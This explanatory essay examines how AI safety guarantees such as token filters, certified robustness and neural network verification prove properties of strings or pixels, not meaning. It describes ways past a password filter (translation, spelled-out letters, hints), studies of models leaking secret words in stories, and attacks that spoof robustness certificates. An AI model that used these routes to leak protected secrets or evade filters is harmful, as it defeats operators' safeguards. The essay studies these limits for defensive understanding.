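# When safety guarantees attach to tokens or inputs rather than to meaning

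## What a safety guarantee proves and what it assumes

A safety guarantee for an AI system is an exact statement about what the system will or won't do, together with a proof. Testing a chatbot on a thousand prompts shows how it answers those thousand, while a proof can cover every prompt of a given kind, including ones attackers haven't thought of yet.

Proofs need exact objects, so these guarantees concern things a computer can compare without judgement, such as pixel values, database records and strings of characters. Most of the harms people worry about depend on meaning. A leaked secret does damage because of what a reader learns from it, and the same information can be worded in many ways. Concluding that a system is safe therefore requires a second claim, often unwritten, that a system with the proved property will not do the harm.

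### Tokens, embeddings, specifications and certificates

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, reads and writes text in *tokens*, short runs of characters that are often a word or part of one. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end.

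A rule about particular tokens is weaker than a rule about text, because a model can read the same text divided into different tokens. Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. This gives each text one standard division, but the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the text's length. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "cat" with the space before it, which can be one token, or a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". Models read non-standard divisions surprisingly well. One that Zheng and colleagues tested kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks when they divided its input at random.

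An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text or an image. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, is the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A *specification* is a formal statement of the property someone wants to prove. A *certificate* is a proof that a system meets its specification, or a bound that holds with stated confidence. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certified program can still fail to do what a person asked for. In its example, the person asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since an empty list has no items out of order. A verifier, the software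 that checks such proofs, will certify this useless program because it receives only the specification and not the English request.

### Three questions

Anyone who wants to know what a guarantee is worth can put three questions to it:

1. Over which objects does it quantify? "For every input list" and "for every image within this distance of that one" are very different promises.
2. Which predicate does it prove? A predicate is a property that each object either has or lacks, such as being in increasing order.
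3. Which *linking assumption* connects the predicate to harm? This is the unproved claim that satisfying the specification prevents the thing people fear.

For the sorting program, the guarantee covers every input list, and the predicate is that the output is in order. The linking assumption is that any program whose output is in order sorts its input. This is false, but a programmer can fix it by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Sorting is an easy case because two short conditions capture everything the person meant.

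### The password "walnut"

Suppose a chatbot's instructions contain the password "walnut" and tell it never to reveal the word. The company doesn't trust the chatbot to obey, so it adds a filter.

A filter that guarantees a model never writes "walnut" has to track characters, because a model without a "walnut" token could still write "wal" and then "nut". The filter stores the length of the longest prefix of "walnut" that the text currently ends with, ignoring capitals. Before each step, it checks how each candidate token would change this length, letter by letter, and gives zero probability to any token that would bring it to six. The proof is by induction. The empty text does not contain "walnut", and if the text so far doesn't contain it, no permitted token can complete it, so no finished reply contains it. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) sketches the same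 kind of argument for any pattern that a regular expression, a standard notation for text patterns, can describe.

This result is strong because it covers every reply to every prompt, however devious. The predicate is that the reply does not contain those six letters in a row. The linking assumption is that a reply without that sequence does not give the password away.

A user asks for the secret in German and the chatbot answers "Walnuss". The filter counts five matching letters, then resets to zero at the "s". Another user asks for the letters one at a time and gets "W, A, L, N, U, T", where the commas keep the count from passing one. A third asks for a hint, and the chatbot describes a nut whose kernel looks like a tiny brain. All three replies satisfy the theorem and reveal the password. The company can add "Walnuss" and the comma-separated spelling to the filter, and the new theorem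 will also be true. But there will always be other languages, ciphers and riddles, and theorems about computation rule out a perfect filter for meaning in general.

Models leak in this way even when no one attacks them. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, so a filter for the word would have passed them all. But one model, given the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and a model that read the story as the guesser named the word on its first try. Across all seven models, the guesser named the exact word within 20 tries for 45 of 210 stories. In an easier test, the guesser received two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. For four of the models, it was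 right 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

So what did the company actually want? Roughly, that nobody reading the replies should learn anything about the password. One can state this exactly. For every conversation *c*, every reply *r* and any two candidate passwords *w* and *w′*, the probability of *r* given *c* should be the same whether the chatbot holds *w* or *w′*:

P(*r* | *c*, *w*) = P(*r* | *c*, *w′*).

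If that holds, no reader can extract the password from the replies, in any language or code, because the replies would have been just as likely with a different password. The formula constrains what the replies depend on, not what they mean, and Holtzman and West's two-story test in effect checks for violations of that constraint. Short jokes passed the test. One model told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words, and the guesser did no better than chance with any model's jokes.

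The property is hard to prove for a model that has the password in its input. A chatbot that must recognise the correct password can't have the property, because whether it accepts a guess depends on the password. The simple solution is to keep the password out of the model's input and have a separate program check guesses. Designers who do put secrets in the input tend to rely on instructions. A prompt in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) forbids the model to output the secret in whole or in part, to paraphrase, transliterate, encode or hash it, or to confirm or deny guesses. This is much closer than the filter to the rule the company wanted, but there is no proof that the model will follow it.

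### Two ways for a true guarantee to fail

"Walnuss" illustrates one kind of failure, in which the filter is guaranteed to exclude a set of texts but the damaging reply isn't in that set.

The other kind happens inside the set, when the guarantee forces a wrong answer. Suppose a user who knows nothing of any password asks for the English word for "Walnuss". The only correct answer is "walnut", which the filter forbids. Certificates for classifiers can go wrong in the same way. A certificate that a label stays constant under every small change to an input also covers small changes that alter the input's meaning, and in those cases the guaranteed label is wrong.

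Both failures come from the choice of set and predicate, not from an error in the proof, so rechecking the induction or using better verification software would not help.

Shrinking one failure often enlarges the other. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play Taboo, the game of describing a target word without using certain forbidden words, on 194 Italian cards. One of their filters banned every token that overlapped with the stem of a forbidden word, so as to catch inflected and derived forms too. It sometimes suppressed words that were perfectly appropriate and merely shared a root with a forbidden one. Candussio and colleagues therefore built a second filter that waits for a complete word before deciding. Under this filter a small Google model's descriptions put the target among a guesser's ten likeliest words 17.0% of the time, against 11.3% when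 the model had only an instruction to avoid the forbidden words. Blocking words did not block the idea. (Some of the difference may come from descriptions in which the model blurted out the target itself, which the filter did not cover.)

Overblocking can itself leak a secret. A user who asks the chatbot to repeat a list of nuts will notice which one it can't write. Holtzman and West found something similar when they told models to avoid every theme associated with the secret. The guesser then named the word in only 2 of 210 stories, but in the two-story test it did far worse than chance with most models. For one model, it picked the right story only 25% of the time, so a reader who knew to reverse its guesses would be right 75% of the time.

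The same two faults occur in programming. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an evaluation of AI models that write specifications, one model should have required that two paired numbers share no common factor but required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another model wrote an output condition so elaborate that it rejected correct solutions.

### The specification gap

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) states the problem most explicitly. It proposes that AI agents, systems that act as well as answer, attach a short proof to each important action. The operator writes the policy as a logical predicate, and a compiler turns it into algebra in which zero means true and any positive number means false. For example, "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², and "both of these hold" becomes the sum of two such terms. The agent then supplies a cryptographic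 proof that the result is zero, which the recipient checks without trusting the agent or repeating its work.

Gabbay notes that the certificate proves that the encoded predicate holds, under the assumptions of the proof system, but not that the predicate reflects safety, the law or anyone's ethics. This specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone", and Gabbay leaves it to governance and risk management. Under such a scheme, the reply "Walnuss" could carry a valid certificate that it does not contain "walnut", and anyone could verify the certificate.

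The gap also appears with notions more precise than harm. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified. In the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, one routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code met every proof obligation, but ordinary tests with known answers found the fault.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that an AI system quickly proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The formal statement used whole-number division, which drops remainders, so *n* to the power 3/2 became *n* to the power 1. The proof was valid, but the theorem it proved was not the intended one. Tao was not very worried, because a wrong lemma causes trouble as soon as somebody tries to use it, provided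 that the final theorems are stated correctly. But a safety specification is usually the final theorem itself, so no later step would reveal an error in it before it caused harm.

People can still look for evidence that a specification is right. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs that both satisfy it can return different outputs for the same valid input, and strong if no such pair exists. Software can sometimes determine which it is. The empty-list trick depends on a weak specification, so this check would catch it. But a strong specification can still be wrong. Amster and colleagues discuss one that was meant to describe removing the first element of an array but describes removing the last. It is strong because it allows exactly one output for each input.

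To catch faults of this kind, Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. On specifications in the programming language Dafny, the method gave the right verdict 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and faulty examples, against 84.0% for a single model shown the request and specification together. All 182 faulty examples had passed formal verification. This is useful evidence about the linking assumption, but it comes from a *judge*, a model or person standing in for the truth about meaning, and judges make mistakes. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software with machine-checked proofs, accepts that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches informal intent, and instead tries to falsify the match.

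Another sensible response is to write the assumption down. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) names each assumption about human language inside the formal proof. One example is an assumed oracle (an idealised source of correct answers) for whether two sentences are paraphrases. These assumptions remain unproved, but an auditor can find and reject them.

### What "semantic" means in these papers

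Many papers promise "semantic" guarantees, but the word has at least three senses in this literature. Only one of them covers a case like "Walnuss" revealing a password.

In ordinary speech, "semantics" refers to what a sentence means to a competent reader. Koomullil uses "semantic verification" for something even more demanding, checking that a statement such as "this diagnosis is correct" is true of the outside world, and does not attempt it.

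Nagy and colleagues use "semantics" as programming language researchers do, to mean what a program does as opposed to how its text looks. Their toy task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the model has written "1+2", their system forbids "+" as the next token, because that would fix 2 as one of the numbers, but it allows another "2", because the text can still become "1+221". The serious applications are keeping a program equivalent to a reference program and preventing operations from receiving the wrong type of data. *AGDecode* (2026) likewise counts type safety and the scoping of variables as semantic. These valuable properties go well beyond spelling, but a program can have all of them and still delete its user's files.

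The remaining sense is closeness of embeddings. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify how far an image's embedding can move towards a description before the model's label changes. In one example, a photograph of a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, keeps its label as the embedding moves towards "triangular gyoza", up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, after which the model labels it a samosa. The linking assumption is that cosine similarity measures the strength of a semantic attribute, and the paper states this as a numbered assumption.

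For text, at least, similarity scores can fail badly as a measure of meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that they mostly reflect topic, which "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, while the check flags only scores below 0.60. The test sets were small, and in controlled comparisons the best embedding models did distinguish reversals from paraphrases fairly well. But when Frias put one of the better models into the check, it did no better than chance on separately written text.

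Some uses fit none of these senses. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) defines the "semantic" distance between two prompts as the number of token positions at which they differ, within the part an attacker may alter. By that measure, replacing a word with "not" is a change of one.

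## Image classifiers certified within a pixel distance

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab". In the early 2010s researchers found they could make neural networks mislabel a photograph by altering its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks broke most of them.

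A certificate applies to one picture and one distance. It proves that the classifier gives the same label to every picture within that distance of the original, whatever attack might produce it. The linking assumption is that every picture within that distance still shows the same thing as the original.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1, that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The ℓ2 distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single number. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one number from 0 to 1, or a thousand numbers by 8/255 each.

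### Randomized smoothing

Solvers that reason through a network neuron by neuron struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture *x*, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
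2. Run the original network, called the base classifier, on all the copies. The label with the most votes is the output of a new "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the votes, work out a lower bound *p*A on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and an upper bound *p*B on the probability of any other label.
4. Compute the radius *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)), where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*.

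The theorem is that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within ℓ2 distance *R* of *x*.

Suppose σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel by 163 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 5 levels each, and the label would stay the same. If *p*A were 0.99 and *p*B were 0.01, the radius would be about 1.16.

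The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Altering the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. To find out how much they could change, Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes, out of all those that give the winning label to at least 90% of the original cloud. It turns out to be one that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. On the shifted cloud, this worst classifier gives the winning label with probability

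Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the alteration. In the example this is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 50%, a tie, at 0.64. Any other base classifier does at least as well. The bound is also tight. For any alteration larger than *R*, some base classifier with the same vote shares would produce a different label, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone.

In practice nobody can compute the vote probabilities exactly, so the software estimates them from samples and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies for each picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certifying 50,000 pictures that way takes more than 1,500 GPU hours.

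The main alternative is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, called its Lipschitz constant. If the top label's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin *m*, no alteration with ℓ2 size up to *m*/(√2·*L*) can change the label. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee is certain. Without a known *L*, a large margin does not show that the label is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture.

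Sometimes the certificate itself is wrong, because the theorem is about real numbers and the certifier is a program. Brau and colleagues report that another team found exploitable flaws in the reference software while formally verifying a certifier of this kind. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded inside that radius.

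Even a sound certificate shows only that a label is stable. If a network confidently labels a swan as a hook, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same label to every image within the certified distance. Certifying that the label is correct would require knowing the true label when the network runs, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current approach "comes close".

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

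Researchers therefore combine the certificates with a labelled test set. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at that radius. Some of the best recent results that hold with certainty come from *LipNeXt*, a Lipschitz-bounded network with up to two billion parameters (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The table compares them with the original smoothing results and with those of BRONet, the best previous network in the LipNeXt paper's ImageNet comparison. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories.

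| Classifier | Pictures | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
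| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

A radius of 0.14 allows a change of only about one brightness level in each of a thousand pixels, out of about 50,000 in an ImageNet picture at the usual resolution. Even at this radius, the 2026 network gives a correct, certified label to less than half of ImageNet. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is still below what smoothing achieved in 2019, although smoothing needs thousands of runs per picture and leaves a small chance of error.

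*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still counts smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the two leading approaches for ℓ2 distance. Since the smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, researchers can freely improve that classifier. One popular improvement cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise, before the classifier labels it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gets better certificates by also training the classifier to cope with the slightly odd pictures the cleaning produces.

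*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger jump in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison to 81.0%. Both figures are for an ℓ1 distance of 3, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of all the pixel differences. But the calculation replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation, so the reliability of the 81.0% figure depends on how accurate that approximation is.

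Lipschitz certificates have not yet carried over to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the operation that relates parts of a transformer's input to each other, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

### When the right label changes inside the ball

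Certified accuracy counts the original label as correct for every picture in the ball, without anyone looking at those pictures to check. Researchers certified much larger balls for handwritten digits than for photographs, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked pictures inside the digit balls in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

They distinguish two kinds of mistake. Let *f* be the classifier and *O* the oracle, which gives the label people would agree on. Let *x* be a picture that *f* labels correctly.

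- A *sensitivity* adversarial example is a picture *x*\* within distance ε of *x* for which *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The definition takes for granted that the right label is still *O*(*x*).
- An *invariance* adversarial example is a picture *x*\* within distance ε of *x* for which *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), although *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*) and people still recognise *x*\* as something on the list.

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a set pixel distance of the original. This rules out sensitivity examples within that distance, where a small change to the image alters the classifier's label but not the correct one. If an image within that distance shows something else, the certificate also guarantees an invariance example, where the correct label changes but the classifier's does not. This failure is known as *excessive invariance*.

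To find such pictures, Tramèr and colleagues took test digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and searched the training set for similar-looking digits of another class. The search allowed small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then altered each original towards its match as far as the distance limit permitted. They made 100 pictures this way at ℓ∞ distance 0.4, which lets every pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the hand-made ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new label.

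The team then tested the pictures on a network with a certificate for exactly this distance. Its makers had proved that it would keep the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST under any alteration up to 0.4. On the automatic pictures, the network's label matched the original test label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate, but matched the label people now gave only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had changed the label on 88% of those pictures, so a network that always kept the original label would get the same result. The proof was correct, but in these cases it guaranteed a label that people now considered wrong.

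Other highly robust networks also did badly. One scored 60% by the usual measure under attacks at distance 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the pictures whose human label changed after the automatic alteration. An ordinary network with no defence agreed with people on 51% of those pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy example to show how a network can do so well on a test set while ignoring what makes a 3 a 3. Suppose the true label is the sign of a number *x*₁, which is either +½ or −½. In the collected data, another number, *x*₂, is either +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as *x*₁. A classifier that uses only *x*₂ keeps its label under any change smaller than 1, so its certified accuracy is almost perfect at a radius of 0.99. But a change of just over ½ to *x*₁ reverses the true label without changing the classifier's output. MNIST has features like *x*₂. For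 example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a picture shows an 8, but only because the digits in the collection are so neatly centred and straightened.

### The trade-off and Lemma 4

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of radius avoids the problem. They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label. Pixel distances are far from meeting this condition. In one of their examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that leaves the bird recognisable.

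For a picture *x*, let ε\* be the pixel distance to the nearest picture with a different label. If pixel distance is misaligned at *x*, some picture with the same label lies further away than ε\*. A certificate with a radius below ε\* doesn't cover that picture, so the classifier may still get it wrong. If the radius is above ε\*, the certificate also covers the nearest picture with a different label and forces the classifier to mislabel it.

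A perfect classifier makes neither mistake, but its label around *x* stays constant only up to ε\*. The argument is against always aiming for a larger radius.

Their Lemma 4 states that constructing a better distance, one that is aligned, is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The short proof covers both directions.

With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one labelled example of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest example. Alignment makes a new picture of a 7 closer to the stored 7 than to any other stored digit, so the label would always be right, and ten examples would be enough to read every legible handwritten digit.

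Conversely, a perfect classifier could be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two pictures the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

So anyone who could state the ideal specification for an image certificate would already have the perfect classifier, and would have little need to certify an imperfect one. This result is narrower than it may seem, because alignment is a very strong requirement. Every photograph of a goldfinch must be closer to every other photograph of a goldfinch than to anything else. A useful certificate requires only that the ball around one picture contains nothing with a different label. A safe underestimate of ε\* is enough for that, and people can often supply one without solving the whole task. The lemma also doesn't rule out distances that are right most of the time, or sets of pictures defined without any distance.

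Current certified radii for photographs are probably too small to include changes in what the picture shows. The pineapple alteration was 19 times as large as the largest radius in the LipNeXt results. A smaller alteration would also have worked, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change. They also cite work in which changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet category. Still, the digit result depended on a radius that nobody can yet match on ImageNet.

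Using a small radius may not remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did. Rotating and shifting the training pictures reduced the effect, but networks trained against large changes remained worse than the undefended one. This evidence concerns how people train robust networks, so it doesn't show that a certificate for a small radius is false or useless.

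### Valid certificates for wrong labels

A certificate that covers only a small pixel distance leaves attackers free to make larger changes. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ measure but hard for a person to spot, because they are smooth and mostly lighten or darken the picture without shifting its colours. The attack looks for a change that makes the network mislabel both the picture and noisy copies of it. The smoothed classifier then certifies the wrong label, in one case labelling a picture of a black swan as a hook.

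These "spoofed" certificates can look better than genuine ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural pictures. ImageNet was harder to attack. With the same σ, altered pictures averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61, though the attack tried only ten of the possible wrong labels. The paper also attacks networks certified by a different method, which tracks how far each neuron's value can move when every pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels. For the larger networks of this type, about 33% of altered pictures got a wrong label with a certificate, while 29% of natural pictures got a right label with one.

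Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced by certifiable systems". Each certificate is a true statement about the pictures near the altered one, and the original photograph isn't among them. The attack defeats a system that treats a large certified radius as a sign that a picture is genuine or its label correct, much as answering "Walnuss" defeats a filter for "walnut".

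### Certifying rotations, brightness and other named changes

Because pixel distance can be a poor guide to what a picture shows, some guarantees cover named harmless changes instead. A photograph of a car rotated by 10 degrees still shows a car, although the rotation moves it a long way in ℓ2 distance. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies that a classifier's label stays the same for every setting of a named transformation within a range, such as every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Brightness is another such change, and random changes in brightness of up to 40% cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

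The method extends randomized smoothing. For brightness, the software classifies many copies of the picture with randomly chosen brightness and takes the most common label. The mathematics is fairly clean because two changes in brightness combine into one. Rotation is messier because the computer has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so rotating twice doesn't give exactly the same picture as rotating once by the total angle. Li and colleagues sample angles across the whole range and prove a bound on the error at angles between the samples. They certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within 30 degrees.

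Here, a person's judgement that a certain change is harmless within a certain range stands in for meaning. This is a much better linking assumption than pixel distance, because anyone can check it by looking at a few rotated pictures. It can still fail, for example when a 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9, but narrowing the range fixes that.

The drawback is that the proof applies only to the transformations on the list and the combinations that Li and colleagues worked out, and a Shadow Attack is not on the list. They found that their classifiers also held up well against some kinds of corruption they hadn't planned for, but this is a test result that no certificate covers.

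### Certifying along a direction described in words

Many changes that people care about, such as a different shape or style, have no formula like the one for rotation. Yang and colleagues' method, which produced the gyoza certificate described earlier, lets the user describe the change in a text prompt. It works on models that embed pictures and texts in the same space and label a picture with the text whose embedding is closest.

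The user supplies two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". Their embeddings define a plane. The software splits the picture's embedding into a part in that plane and a part at right angles to it. It then turns the part in the plane towards the second prompt, through an angle φ, and leaves the rest alone. At each angle, the lead of one label over another is

*A* cos φ + *B* sin φ + *C*,

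where *A*, *B* and *C* are numbers computed from the embeddings. Solving for the angles where the lead is zero shows exactly where the label can change. There is no sampling, and between those angles the label provably stays the same.

The label at each point on the path applies to an embedding, and nobody has shown that a photograph of a more triangular dumpling would produce that embedding. The method assumes that similarity as the model measures it reflects similarity in meaning, and this assumption is harder to inspect than a range of rotations.

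Yang and colleagues tested their prompt-based path by comparing it with sequences of pictures in which the attribute really does change. They measured the share of the path over which the original label stays the same. Across eight sets of real photographs, the average gap in this share between the path and the pictures ranged from zero to 26.8 percentage points, and was largest for aircraft seen from different viewpoints. They warn that a gap of zero, which was common, may only mean that the label never changed in the comparison pictures either. They also used the model itself to order the real photographs, so the comparison is not independent of what it tests.

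Yang and colleagues allow for some mismatch between the real picture and the path. If the picture's embedding lies within a distance δ of the path, the label is still guaranteed wherever its lead over each rival exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. Using this guarantee requires a value for δ. They tried a range of values but left estimating δ for real pictures to later work, since it would need further human annotation.

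## Formal verification of neural networks and the source of its specifications

A pixel certificate settles one narrow question, whether a classifier's label can change close to a given picture. Formal verification covers a much wider range of properties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the problem as deciding whether a network *f* satisfies

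for all *x*, *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*)).

*P* is a condition on the network's numerical inputs, and *Q* is a condition on its numerical outputs. Both are usually made of linear inequalities. A verifier tries to find a counterexample, an input that meets *P* but whose output breaks *Q*, or to prove that none exists.

For a pixel certificate, *P* is "every pixel value is within ε of a given photograph" and *Q* is "the goldfinch score is the highest". For a network that advises pilots, *P* might describe another aircraft's position and *Q* might rule out certain advice. The verifier handles both cases the same way, and people have to supply *P* and *Q*.

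### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

The following network adapts an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. It has two inputs and two neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

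Suppose *P* says that *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and *Q* says that *y* is at most 2.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂. After ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so *y* lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because 4 is more than 2.5. It is loose because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same *x*₂. The first neuron reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1 and the second only when *x*₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

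A method called CROWN keeps track of such connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines in place of fixed numbers. When *z* is between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is never more than *z*/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time *x*₂ cancels out, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It's still too high.

The remaining option is to split the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron's input is positive:

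- If neither is positive, *y* = 0.
- If only the first is positive, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is positive, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 2.
- If both are positive, *y* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.

So *y* never exceeds 2, and the property holds. If *Q* had been *y* ≤ 1.5, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, where *y* is 2.

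A verifier that uses only interval or straight-line bounds is *incomplete*. It never certifies a false property, but it may return "unknown" for a true one, as both methods did here. A *complete* verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it reaches a definite answer or runs out of time. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but the worst case is probably unavoidable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method is always fast for NP-complete problems.

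### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. An *instance* is one network with one *P*, one *Q* and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances.

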